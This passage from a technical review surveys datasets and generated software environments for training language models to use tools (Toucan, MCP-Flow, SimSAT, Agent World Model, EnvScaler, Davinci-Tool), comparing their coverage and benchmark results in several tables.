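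Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues released Toucan in October 2025. After the filtering described earlier, they had 495 servers with more than 2,000 tools. They used these to produce 1,527,259 trajectories, 567,262 of which have more than one turn. When a trajectory includes a tool call, the response came from running the real tool. No earlier public dataset combined real tools, responses from running them, and conversations on this scale.

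Five open models wrote the tasks, using three strategies:

- **Single server.** The model writes a task that needs one to three of a server's tools. Popular servers come up more often.
- **Several servers.** The program picks up to three servers from the same or different subject areas. The model outlines ways to connect them before it writes the task.
- **Featured servers.** The model sees the documentation of all 25 hand-picked servers and chooses its own combination.

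Toucan's featured strategy avoids a problem with ToolBench, where ChatGPT had to invent a reason to use whatever tools it received. Most Toucan tasks also come with more tools than they need, so the model has to choose which to use.

Another model, Kimi-K2, rated each task from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including realism and how easy the answer was to verify. Three models then solved the tasks by calling the live servers. A program discarded trajectories with no tool calls or with failed tool responses, and one of the three models, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the rest, including some of its own, for completeness and conciseness. Discarding the failed responses removed errors that real services produce and simulated ones often get wrong, so Toucan gives a model little practice in recovering from them.

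This process produced only single-turn tasks with suitable tools, so the researchers added three extensions:

- **Irrelevance.** They shuffled the server documentation between tasks, so that the available tools could no longer do the job, and kept only trajectories in which the model made no call.
- **Diversification.** They rewrote tasks with new personas, settings or constraints but kept the same tools.
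- **Multi-turn.** They split a task into successive questions, or had a model write a follow-up to a finished conversation.

The follow-ups aren't always useful. In one published example, a user asks why a name like "blockscout.eth" might appear in place of an Ethereum address. The model looks up the name and includes the address in its explanation. The user then asks it to look up the same name and provide the address. This counts as a second turn, but the model had already given the address in the first.

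The full dataset also includes poor solutions. In another example, a user wants to update a company's policy document, which requires three tools. The model used only one of them, and the judge gave the solution 2 out of 5 for completeness. For their own experiments, Xu and colleagues used only trajectories that called every required tool and had high ratings. They trained on 119,300 records, about 8 percent of the dataset:

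| Part of the training set | Records |
|---|---|
| Original single-turn tasks | 28,300 |
| Irrelevance | 40,000 |
| Diversification | 15,800 |
| Multi-turn | 35,200 |

### What Toucan improved

The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. Each cell gives the score before and after training, in percent:

| Model | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn | τ-bench | τ²-bench | τ²-bench, telecom only |
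|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.10 → 58.26 | 12.88 → 22.62 | 15.03 → 22.48 | 16.08 → 17.77 | 16.70 → 10.50 |
| 14B | 57.69 → 65.09 | 19.75 → 35.25 | 30.85 → 35.24 | 24.46 → 30.43 | 20.18 → 20.18 |
| 32B | 61.73 → 70.45 | 26.38 → 46.50 | 38.76 → 42.33 | 29.40 → 31.60 | 21.11 → 20.20 |

Training helped all three models on average, but none improved on the telecom tasks, where the customer also has tools. Toucan's simulated users only send messages, so models trained on its conversations get no direct practice at guiding a customer who has tools.

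The researchers also tested the models on MCP-Universe, which has 231 tasks on 11 real MCP servers. Most of these servers need careful configuration, so Toucan doesn't include them. The trained models still outperformed other open models of similar size on most types of task, which is good evidence that practice with one set of real tools helps with others.

The most informative experiment added the parts of the training set one at a time. All the scores are for the 14B model:

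| Training data | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn | BFCL, no suitable function | τ-bench, airline | τ-bench, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 19.75% | 68.46% | 17.25% | 44.46% |
| Single-turn | 60.16% | 34.38% | 46.88% | 15.50% | 36.95% |
| + Irrelevance | 64.74% | 30.38% | 77.85% | 16.75% | 41.63% |
| + Diversification | 64.56% | 32.50% | 75.45% | 17.25% | 43.70% |
| + Multi-turn | 65.09% | 35.25% | 75.96% | 22.00% | 48.48% |

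Training on single-turn data alone raised the model's overall BFCL score from 57.69 to 60.16 percent but lowered its τ-bench retail score from 44.46 to 36.95. A researcher who looked only at BFCL would have concluded that the data improved the model's tool use and missed that it had become worse at customer service.

Single-turn data produced nearly all of the improvement on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. BFCL's user messages are fixed, so a model can do well by making the right series of calls, but in τ-bench it also has to get the details from the customer.

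The retail score may have fallen because the model learned to make calls when it shouldn't. Every single-turn record contains a call, and after training on these records the model was much more likely to make one even when no function was suitable, as the column for such requests shows. On retail tasks, it would probably act before it had the customer's details or consent. Adding records without calls recovered more than half of the lost retail points.

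Adding the multi-turn records then raised the retail score from 43.70 to 48.48 percent and the airline score from 17.25 to 22.00 percent. This gain can't be attributed to the multi-turn format alone, because the last stage also increased the number of records and introduced new questions and solutions. Xu and colleagues didn't test adding the same number of single-turn records instead.

### Collecting servers automatically

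*MCP-Flow* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for servers. Its web agent, a language model that operates a browser, goes through six MCP marketplaces and copies each server's configuration file. The agent follows general instructions, so it needs little adjustment for a new site, whereas an ordinary crawler needs code for each site's layout.

The same server may appear under different names, so the researchers treated two listings as duplicates if their tool descriptions were identical. A program then installed each server or connected to its web address, and read its list of tools. Like Toucan, MCP-Flow leaves out servers that need an access key.

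The resulting collection has 1,166 servers with 11,536 tools, over twice as many servers as Toucan. For each tool, a language model wrote five requests, filled in any missing details and made the wording harder. GPT-4o then wrote the matching tool calls. The researchers removed requests that closely resembled the tool's description, because those would make choosing the right tool too easy.

MCP-Flow's final dataset has 68,733 pairs of a request and a call, but only 6,439 full trajectories, because only 356 servers returned valid responses. For most of its servers, the dataset has real documentation but no valid responses to calls.

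The main experiment gave models a request and ten tools, and asked for one call:

| Model | Right tool, new servers | Correct call, familiar tools | Correct call, new servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.8% | 57.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on MCP-Flow | 98.4% | 81.2% | 59.8% |

Training increased correct calls by 23.4 points for familiar tools and 13.0 points for new servers, so just over half of the benefit carried over. The choice of tools was nearly perfect, but it was made easier because the researchers drew the other tools at random and most had nothing to do with the request. With 100 tools to choose from, the trained model picked the right one 81.7 percent of the time.

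GPT-4o's score also raises doubts about the measure, because GPT-4o matched the reference calls only 50.8 percent of the time on new servers, even though it had written them itself when given only the correct tool. Some of the mismatches are probably reasonable calls with different argument values, and the trained model's score may have improved partly because it learned how the reference calls fill in arguments.

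Wang, Niu and colleagues also had their model make the first call on GAIA, a set of difficult questions that require web searches and other tools, before another model took over. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 10.68 to 21.36 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 55.34 to 57.28. These percentages fit a set of 103 questions, which would mean 11 more correct answers for Qwen and two more for Claude. The researchers acknowledge that MCP-Flow mainly covers single-turn requests and that its servers may stop working.

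### Training against live servers

Toucan and MCP-Flow provide recorded examples. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, June 2026) instead lets models call live servers during reinforcement learning. The servers run each call and keep the resulting changes. There are 343 tools across 20 MCP servers, for purposes such as banking, email and shopping. The researchers built the servers themselves, using the real protocol but simulating services such as the bank. Each attempt has its own copy of the data, so a transfer in one attempt doesn't change the balance in another.

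Before a language model writes a request, a program queries the server for existing accounts, cities or devices. This prevents the invented values that spoiled many ToolBench tasks. If a call fails during the conversation, the model writing the solution can correct it, try another tool, or give up and explain the problem. The program later replays the conversation from the same starting data and discards it if more than 30 percent of the calls produce errors. Some mistakes and recoveries therefore stay in the data, unlike in Toucan.

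The 13,517 examples include 10,895 conversations about the 20 services. The rest teach the model to ask for clarification or to avoid unnecessary calls.

During training, a program rewards valid calls that cover the required steps in the right order, with extra credit for correct tool names and argument values. This alone would encourage a model to make too many calls, since any extra call might happen to match a required step. The researchers therefore set a budget of B = n + ⌈n/2⌉ calls, where n is the number in the reference solution. A four-call task has a budget of six. The penalty for going over is

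0.5 × (calls − B) / B

so nine calls would cost 0.25 before weighting. When the researchers removed the allowance and set B = n, the BFCL multi-turn score of Qwen3-4B was 22.4 percent instead of 29.0. Some extra calls, such as looking up information before acting, are apparently worth allowing.

The researchers also used the same data for supervised fine-tuning:

| Model | BFCL multi-turn: before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | τ²-bench: before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
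|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8% | 26.2% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 25.8% | 11.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 22.5% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4% | 29.0% | 33.5% | 24.9% | 19.6% | 31.3% |

Fine-tuning lowered the τ²-bench scores of three of the four models, while reinforcement learning raised all four. Training data that covers tools and turns well evidently doesn't guarantee a better agent if the model only imitates it.

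The BFCL gains are less convincing. When Abdelaziz and colleagues had a different language model generate the data, Qwen3-4B scored 22.6 percent instead of 29.0, a difference they describe as within noise. The other three models gained between 0.1 and 3.7 points, less than that 6.4-point difference, so their gains could also be noise. Several of the 20 servers also cover the same subjects as BFCL's multi-turn tasks, including file systems, vehicles and stock trading.

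### The tools people install

Toucan and MCP-Flow both exclude services that need an access key, which may have kept services such as Notion and GitHub out of Toucan. Knowing which tools people use would help show how much this matters. Evidence is limited, partly because most studies describe whole servers rather than individual tools, as *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out.

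Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, provides the best available measurements. He had a language model classify 177,436 public MCP tools and compared the tools on offer with downloads from two software registries:

| Type of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads or retrieves information | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses or plans | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Changes something | 36.0% | 64.8% |

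Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27 to 65 percent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Much of the growth came from general tools that control a browser or a computer. A dataset that samples public tools evenly would therefore contain a larger share of lookup tools than people install. Toucan partly corrects for popularity, but only among servers that need no credentials.

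That restriction probably removes many popular services. Companies such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub publish official servers for their own products. Official servers contain only about 5 percent of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A payment service is of little use without an account, though some official servers, such as Microsoft's browser-control server, don't need a login.

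Software development and other IT work accounts for 67 percent of tools and 90 percent of server downloads. The download figure may be too high. Downloads measure installations, not calls, and Stein had download data for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers. The data also leave out remote servers, the only kind in Toucan. On Smithery, which also counts uses of remote servers, IT tools made up about 80 percent.

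### Real documentation is still unreliable

MCP gives documentation a common format, but developers still have to get the content right. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers. They found wrong parameter explanations in 3,449 (32 percent) and missing descriptions of the returned data in 3,093 (29 percent). Repeated tool names affected 73 percent of the servers.

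These faults affect which tools a model picks. When several servers did the same job and one had a description that met the researchers' standards, models chose that one 72 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

Wrong tool descriptions create the same problem for training data as in ToolBench. Running a task based on a wrong description reveals the mistake only if the server returns an error.

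### Regional services and other languages

A large collection can also leave out APIs from most of the world. Zhang and Zhu built the International Tool Calling dataset to address this. It has 3,571 APIs from 40 countries and 17,540 tasks in 29 languages. In one scenario, a Japanese tourist is planning a trip to Lijiang, in China, and the model has to get the local weather and travel information from a Chinese API and answer in Japanese.

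Even this dataset covers countries and languages unevenly. About 64 percent of the APIs are global services, mostly from US providers. The United States and China supply 62 percent of the regional ones, which leaves an average of about 13 APIs for each of the other 38 countries. English accounts for 69 percent of the tasks. Zhang and Zhu acknowledge that Africa and parts of Asia remain underrepresented.

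GPT-4o wrote 44,198 requests from the documentation. Two other models scored them for qualities such as clarity and cultural fit, and human reviewers checked the requests that both rated highly. Three models then proposed solutions, and human experts made the final choice.

Zhang and Zhu scored calls with F1, which is lower when tools or values are wrong or missing. On their own test set, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 from 42.7 to 90.3. The gain was much smaller on ToolAlpaca's test data, where precision, the share of elements in the model's calls that were correct, rose from 40.1 to 50.0 percent. Much of what the model learned was evidently specific to the dataset, though some transferred.

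They also compared training on all languages with training on English alone. On requests in other languages, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored as follows:

| Training data | F1 for calls |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| English tasks only | 79.6 |
| All languages | 88.8 |

Most of the improvement came from English tasks, so much of the skill carries over between languages. The full training set added another 9.2 points, but practice with other languages may not be the only reason, because that set is also larger and probably includes more regional APIs.

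### Public records and very long responses

Government services present another difficulty. Kim and colleagues, in their September 2026 study of Korean public APIs, found that simple questions often require looking up an official code first, and that responses can contain thousands of records. In one task, the user asks how far a company's share price is above the lowest price to which the conversion price of its bonds can fall. The model has to make four calls:

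1. Find the company's code in the corporate disclosure system, 00367482.
2. Use the code to find the bond's minimum conversion price, 532 won.
3. Look up the previous day's closing share price, 1,680 won.
4. Calculate 100 × (1,680 − 532) / 532, which is about 216 percent.

Kim and colleagues wrote MCP servers for ten public platforms and handled the authentication themselves. This gave them 2,318 functions, roughly the number of tools Toucan has from 495 servers. Setting up access by hand can therefore be worthwhile when a platform offers hundreds of functions.

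To generate training tasks, the researchers had a language model propose links between functions, then tested those links on the live services. They counted a mismatch much more heavily than a temporary server error, so that a brief outage wouldn't eliminate a good link. Only 50.2 percent of the proposed links worked, including 62.7 percent of those kept after testing and 14.8 percent of those removed. Datasets that rely on a language model's judgment about which functions fit together may therefore contain many tasks that real services would reject.

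The method also needed a rule for long responses. If a function returns one value, the next call uses it. If it returns two to five values, the model makes a call for each. If it returns more, the task includes a way to narrow them down, such as taking the highest value or keeping only records after a certain date. Without this rule, a task based on a list of 3,000 companies would have thousands of possible next steps.

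The researchers used reinforcement learning on 1,781 tasks, then tested the models on 145 others written by experts, which need five calls on average:

| Model | Korean tasks, one attempt | BFCL, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.6% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 30.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.8% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 43.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.8% | 65.4% |

The trained 9B model came close to the 27B model on the Korean tasks, and both trained models also improved on BFCL, which has entirely different tools. A 4B model trained only on chains of calls solved 23.3 percent of the Korean tasks, while one trained on tasks with parallel calls, some of which also included chains, solved 30.8 percent, almost as many as with the full set.

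The benefit also extended to platforms that the researchers had left out of the training data. Of the 31 tasks that used these platforms, the number that the 4B model solved at least once in four attempts rose by seven, or 22.6 percentage points. However, the platforms were still Korean public services, and the same team had written their MCP servers.

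## Can invented software environments stand in for real APIs?

Abdelaziz and colleagues built an imitation bank because a model can't practise thousands of bank transfers on real accounts. In 2026, several teams had language models build the imitations instead, which let the teams invent hundreds of applications.

A language model can simulate an application by reading each tool call and writing a plausible response, as ChatGPT did for ToolAlpaca. It can also write the application's code and fill its database once, after which ordinary software answers the calls. According to *ToolSpace* (2026), applications simulated by a model are easy to scale but prone to hallucination and inconsistency. Coded applications behave predictably, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) points out that they work only for subjects that someone can specify in a program. A search engine, for example, would be impractical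 to recreate this way.

### A language model that plays the application

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, had a language model play every application. Their method, SimSAT, starts from a list of 12 subject areas, such as finance and travel:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro invents 65 applications and writes documentation for their 1,062 APIs. A program checks that each API has defined parameters and a response format. Nobody writes any code behind the APIs.
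2. GLM-4.7 reads the documentation of one to three applications and writes tasks for them, with instructions to favor the least-used APIs. It also judges whether the tasks are solvable and rewrites the accepted ones as short, natural requests.
3. GLM-5.1 solves the tasks as the agent and also plays the applications.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each finished trajectory three times, and the majority decides.

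For each call, the simulator's prompt contains the API's documentation, the arguments, the user's task, a fictional user's details, the date, and the earlier calls to the same application with their responses. A program checks the arguments before they reach the simulator and checks the format of the response afterwards. GLM-5.1 then checks the response for contradictions with earlier calls and rewrites it if it finds any.

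Of 82,352 generated tasks, about a third passed the first judge, and 13,506 became training records. Human reviewers agreed with the final judge on 95 percent of the 200 trajectories they checked. About 71 percent of the records involve changing data, so unlike most collections of public APIs, they aren't biased towards looking things up. But 74 percent use only one application and 6 percent use three, partly because the agent failed more often on tasks with several applications.

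MirrorAPI learned from real responses, but SimSAT's simulator has no real service to copy, so the researchers could only test whether its responses agreed with the documentation and with each other. A judge model found 96.0 percent of 26,716 responses valid. These came from 1,000 accepted trajectories with about 27 calls each, so if errors were independent, only about a third of the trajectories would have no invalid responses (0.96²⁷). On 469 lookups whose answers depended on an earlier change, the simulator was right 88.7 percent of the time.

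### What SimSAT's records taught

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned small models on these records and tested them on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks with 20 APIs in eight applications. To find out whether memory mattered, they repeated the process with a simulator that saw no earlier calls, much like ToolAlpaca's. They also trained models on older datasets and on Nvidia's Nemotron tool data. The table shows success rates on AppWorld's harder set of tasks and on OfficeBench's three-application tasks:

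| Training data | Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld | Qwen3.5-9B, OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 15.4% | 46.4% |
| ToolAlpaca | 4.9% | 15.7% | 0.2% |
| ToolACE | 8.8% | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Nemotron | 14.4% | 20.8% | 49.6% |
| SimSAT, simulator without memory | 40.6% | 45.1% | 50.4% |
| SimSAT | 43.7% | 65.4% | 60.0% |

None of the invented applications appears in either test, so the models learned something they could use with unfamiliar APIs. For all seven models in the study, a simulator that keeps a record of earlier calls produced better training data than one that doesn't. But on AppWorld, most of the improvement came even without this memory. Qwen3-8B gained 36 points with it and 33 without it.

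Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from learning from GLM-5.1's demonstrations as an agent. GLM-5.1 solves 81.9 percent of the same AppWorld tasks, and when the researchers deleted its written reasoning from the records, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by 20.5 points. The comparison with older datasets is also a little unfair, because Lee and colleagues generated records to match the formats the benchmarks require, which are Python for AppWorld and JSON tool calls for OfficeBench.

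### An application made of code and a database

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write working software. It generated 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a music service, from a list of 100 popular website names. For each scenario, it wrote ten tasks, designed a database to support them, filled it with sample data, and wrote the tools and their code. Whenever something failed to run, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times.

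Writing the tasks first, as BUTTON did, avoids strange requests like those in ToolBench. But the resulting software contains little beyond what its ten tasks require, while a real shop's API also has functions irrelevant to the conversation.

The finished collection has 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 applications costs about $57 in model fees, and a model can then attempt the tasks any number of times without further fees for another model to simulate the application. SimSAT costs 54 cents for each trajectory it generates and judges.

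The databases are very small, however. They average 129 records across 18.5 tables, or about seven per table, whereas AppWorld has 370,000 rows. An agent that can read a whole table in one response gets little practice searching or narrowing down a long list.

For each task, GPT-5 also writes a program that compares the database before and after the attempt. A language model reads this comparison along with the trajectory and sets the reward: 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues gave the decision to a language model because bugs in the software could make a correct attempt look like a failure. In their experiments, models trained with the combined check did better than those trained with the program alone.

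### One shopping task in both designs

In one SimSAT record, a user wants to remove every item that costs more than $20 from a food delivery cart. In shortened form, the calls and simulated responses are:

```text
show_cart()            → ribeye 28.99, salmon 24.50, 2 burgers at 14.99,
                         salad 11.99, pasta 16.99; total 126.00
remove_from_cart(401)  → ribeye removed; total 94.54
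remove_from_cart(405)  → salmon removed; total 67.96
show_cart()            → 2 burgers, salad, pasta; total 67.96
```

The figures add up. GLM-5.1 kept the $3.99 fee and a tax rate of 8.5 percent throughout, although no database stored either.

Suppose the user also wants the agent to order the remaining food and check the payment in a separate wallet application. The simulator's history includes only calls to the application it is currently simulating. When it simulates the wallet, it can infer from the task that there should be an order, but it has no record that the order cost $67.96. It may return a different amount or no payment. The agent would be behaving sensibly if it reported this discrepancy to the user, even though the simulator caused it.

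The cart also fits the task suspiciously well. The simulator had access to the task when it generated the contents, so it included two items over $20. A real cart might have none, and the agent would then have to tell the user there was nothing to remove.

With a coded store, `remove_from_cart` deletes a row from a table and `show_cart` adds up the rows that remain. If the wallet uses the same database, the payment matches the order. A program can then check the result without reading the agent's messages. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, split each task into a list of such checks and give a reward equal to the share that pass. For this task, the checks might be:

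- The ribeye is gone.
- The salmon is gone.
- The other items are still there in the same quantities.

An agent that removes only the ribeye gets 2/3. An agent that does nothing still gets 1/3, because the third check was true from the start.

The coded store can be consistent and still unlike any real one. A real delivery service might add a small-order fee when the subtotal drops from $112.45 to $58.96, or withdraw a discount that requires a minimum purchase. If the language model left such a rule out of the code, the store never applies it, and a check written by the same model won't detect the omission. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their applications' business rules may differ from those of real systems. They also don't simulate slow responses, network problems or the typical failures of real services. Wang and colleagues leave out logins and assume the user has already signed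 in.

### Comparing the two designs

Wang and colleagues compared the designs by using reinforcement learning on the same tasks and tools, once with their code and once with GPT-5 playing the applications. They also tested a model that had trained on EnvScaler's software. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
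| None | 53.83% | 43.88% | 26.44% | 6.70% |
| GPT-5 plays the applications | 52.53% | 41.88% | 31.30% | 6.15% |
| EnvScaler | 36.83% | 45.00% | 39.39% | 5.59% |
| Agent World Model | 65.94% | 45.00% | 33.45% | 11.17% |

Training on the coded applications gave better overall scores than training on GPT-5's simulations on all three tests, for the 4B, 8B and 14B models. Some of the differences are small. On MCP-Universe, which uses real servers, the percentages are consistent with 179 tasks, so the coded version's lead for the 8B model is nine tasks.

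The BFCL results are odd for training meant to teach long tasks, because nearly all of the overall gain came from single-turn requests and the multi-turn score rose by only 1.1 points. The test setup may partly explain this. Every model had to reach its tools through two general functions, `list_tools` and `call_tool`, which the researchers also used in their own training. The EnvScaler model did very badly on single-turn calls but scored 90.30 percent on requests that no function could fulfil, which suggests that it often failed to make any call, perhaps because the interface was unfamiliar.

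These results are compatible with SimSAT's success because the projects used simulation differently. SimSAT could discard a faulty trajectory before any model learned from it. In reinforcement learning, the simulator's mistakes affect attempts that the model is already learning from, and there is no database to check whether the task succeeded. Applications simulated by a model may therefore work better for producing training examples than as practice environments.

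### Bugs and impossible tasks

Code can run without errors and still make a task impossible. When Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their own applications and 100 of EnvScaler's, the judges found bugs in most of them:

| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with bugs | 74% and 83% | 88% and 83% |
| Tasks blocked by faults | 14.0% and 11.5% | 57.1% and 46.8% |

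The first figure in each cell comes from GPT-5.1 and the second from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many bugs affected only unusual inputs, such as a missing value, so a high share of buggy applications doesn't make the data useless. Blocked tasks are more serious, because the model gets a low reward however well it behaves.

EnvScaler had already tested its applications. One language model made 100 calls to each, including invalid ones such as deleting a file that didn't exist. A second model compared the results with the code, and the researchers kept only applications that passed at least 85 percent of the tests. This checks the tools but not whether the later tasks are possible, which may explain why the two teams' assessments differ. Wang and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison, since EnvScaler is a rival method.

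EnvScaler's data still improved models in the team's own tests. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 28.88 to 41.88 percent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and from 38.19 to 44.81 percent on τ-bench.

### Where the designs come from

EnvScaler has 191 applications with about 19 tools each. Song and colleagues chose these applications by having a language model read the tasks in API-Bank and ToolACE and work out what kind of application each task implied. The range of subjects therefore depends on what earlier researchers chose to include in those two datasets.

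*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to real services. A language model with web search looks for subjects that the existing applications don't cover, reads API documentation and usage examples, and designs a new application. Other models write and test the code. The 85 applications have 842 tools, far fewer than Agent World Model has, but their functions are more likely to resemble ones that people use.

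EnvFactory also changes how the simulated user talks. Generated requests often spell out every step because this makes them easier to solve. EnvFactory's language model replaces identifiers with phrases such as "the one I mentioned", leaves out steps the agent can infer, and adds some ambiguity. It also separates values a user would know, such as a city, from internal ones such as a `hotel_id`, which the agent must get from another tool. After training on 2,575 trajectories, Qwen3 models improved by up to 15 percentage points on BFCL and up to 8.6 on MCP-Atlas, a test that uses real MCP servers.

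*ScaleEnv* (2026) describes a method that tests the generated tools, links them in a graph and picks a chain of calls as the core of a task. The method then adds related records and distractions to the starting data, so that the agent can explore and may have several ways to succeed. This addresses one weakness of small databases, which may contain only the records the task needs.

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a different project from Agent World Model, despite the similar name. It has nearly 2,000 environments, according to *Qwen-AgentWorld*. According to *EnvSched* (2026), Agent-World identifies a model's weaknesses during training and generates new tasks to target them, much as RODS did with BFCL's tasks.

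### Combining generated and independently written software

Generated applications may share their author's blind spots, so *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines 191 of them with eight groups of software written by other people, covering services, APIs, workspaces, websites and simulations. The independently written software isn't necessarily commercial. AppWorld is one of the paper's examples of it.

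Software written for another purpose comes without training tasks. To create some, a language model first explores the application and makes changes, such as adding a reminder. Another step turns a successful outcome into a request, in this case to add that reminder. Each request is therefore known to be possible. The program then restores the original data, and the agent tries to fulfil the request with some guidance from the earlier exploration. The attempt enters the dataset only if it reaches the same outcome.

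The researchers also joined generated applications into 246 groups of two to four, each with shared users, linked records and rules that applied across applications. In one task, the agent has to use information from a note about a call with a microscope supplier to update a reminder on the user's phone.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the 30,395 trajectories, which average 6.26 calls. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on different parts of the dataset. Their τ²-bench score covers only the retail and telecom tasks:

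| Training data | Trajectories | τ²-bench | BFCL, multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.4% | 30.4% | 16.9% |
| Independently written software | 13,824 | 78.9% | 57.4% | 28.1% |
| Generated, one application per task | 8,026 | 82.0% | 54.5% | 29.2% |
| Generated, joined applications | 8,545 | 83.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% |
| All generated | 16,571 | 82.9% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Everything | 30,395 | 85.1% | 60.6% | 52.8% |

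When trained only on generated software, the model scored within 2.2 points of the full mixture on τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas, and within 5.0 points on BFCL. Since MCP-Atlas uses real servers, this is some of the best evidence that practice with invented applications carries over to real tools. The joined applications seem to have been especially useful on MCP-Atlas. Adding the independently written software helped most on BFCL, but the full mixture also has nearly twice as many records as the generated part, which may explain some of the gain.

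The researchers then reset a generated application to the middle of a task, which isn't possible with live services. They tried different next steps from the same data and recorded which ones led to success. ToolBench's search could rewind the conversation but not the data. Training on 1,150 pairs of better and worse steps raised the three scores to 88.2, 62.8 and 56.2 percent.

Yuan and colleagues describe all three tests as held out, meaning they excluded the tests' requests and starting data when they built the dataset. This is a weaker guarantee than excluding every similar tool. The MCP-Atlas score covers only the 89 tasks that need no outside access key.

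For comparison, the same model trained on Toucan scored 77.7 percent on τ²-bench, 41.9 on BFCL and 22.5 on MCP-Atlas. Toucan's responses came from real services, so real responses alone evidently don't make a dataset better. But its trajectories came from older models than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the agent's skill may account for much of the gap. A dataset's effect can also depend on the model trained on it. Toucan raised this model's telecom score from 36.0 to 89.5 percent, but it didn't improve any of the Qwen2.5 models on telecom in its creators' tests.

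### What model developers report using

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model with open-source software and largely public data. For reinforcement learning on general tool use, the team started with Agent World Model's 10,000 tasks and kept about 2,000. They removed tasks that neither their model nor a stronger one ever solved, which probably included many broken ones. They also removed those their model already solved reliably, because it had nothing to learn from them. The 2,000 is therefore not an estimate of how many tasks worked.

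This filtering let the team rely on the checking programs alone, without a language model to allow for bugs. They also repaired some of the software and gave the model each tool's documentation directly instead of using `list_tools`. Training raised the model's score from 34.95 to 42.75 percent on MCP-Atlas and from 74.0 to 83.8 percent on τ²-bench's retail tasks. An outside team therefore got useful practice from the invented applications, but only after considerable extra work.

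Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, including Toucan. General tool use made up 39.6 percent of the examples but only 14.2 percent of the text the model was trained to reproduce, because mathematics and coding examples are much longer. One dataset is called AReaL-tau2-data, so this training may have included tasks like those in τ²-bench.

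The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, in general tool use on tasks from an open collection and from commercial suppliers. The tasks offered 1,107 different tools in total and an average of 61.9 each. This is good practice in choosing from a long list, but about 18 such tasks with no tools in common would cover all 1,107.

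Fifty-nine percent of Beam's tool-use tasks have several turns. These average about 13 turns and 30 tool calls, much longer than the records in most public datasets. The suppliers' tasks cover work in areas such as manufacturing, insurance and law. Reflection found that public fine-tuning data leaned towards consumer subjects such as weather and travel, while its reinforcement learning tasks were mostly about business.

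Reflection also tested its tasks for shortcuts. Where a reference solution existed, replaying it had to earn full marks, and doing nothing had to earn zero. The simulated user could never reveal the answer. In half of the training, the model was given every tool's full documentation, and in the other half it had to look tools up through a short directory, which should make it less dependent on one interface. The report's section on tool use doesn't include the number of tasks or how many of the tools came from real services, so Beam's coverage can't be compared with Toucan's.

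Lee and colleagues, who are outside Nvidia, report that the company's Nemotron data uses simulated responses and averages only five steps per trajectory. Most of its tools come from existing datasets or handwritten APIs, and tools invented from scratch appear only in the customer service data. The dataset has about 11 times as much text as SimSAT, but it improved models on AppWorld much less than SimSAT did.

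DeepSeek described a method for generating thousands of working environments for its V3.2 model, and Alibaba's Tongyi team described one for supervised fine-tuning. According to Wang and colleagues, neither released the environments or the software that generated them. Without these, outsiders can't count the tools, look at the starting data or check how closely the invented applications resemble the ones in the tests.

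## Which kinds of coverage help a model use unfamiliar tools?

Most comparisons between datasets change several things at once. Toucan and ToolAlpaca, for example, differ in their tools, tasks and responses, and in the teacher model that wrote the solutions, so we can't tell from their scores which kind of coverage mattered. Tang and colleagues isolated one factor by comparing 10 tools with 400. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple varied four factors and trained 849 models to measure their effects.

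### Four controls

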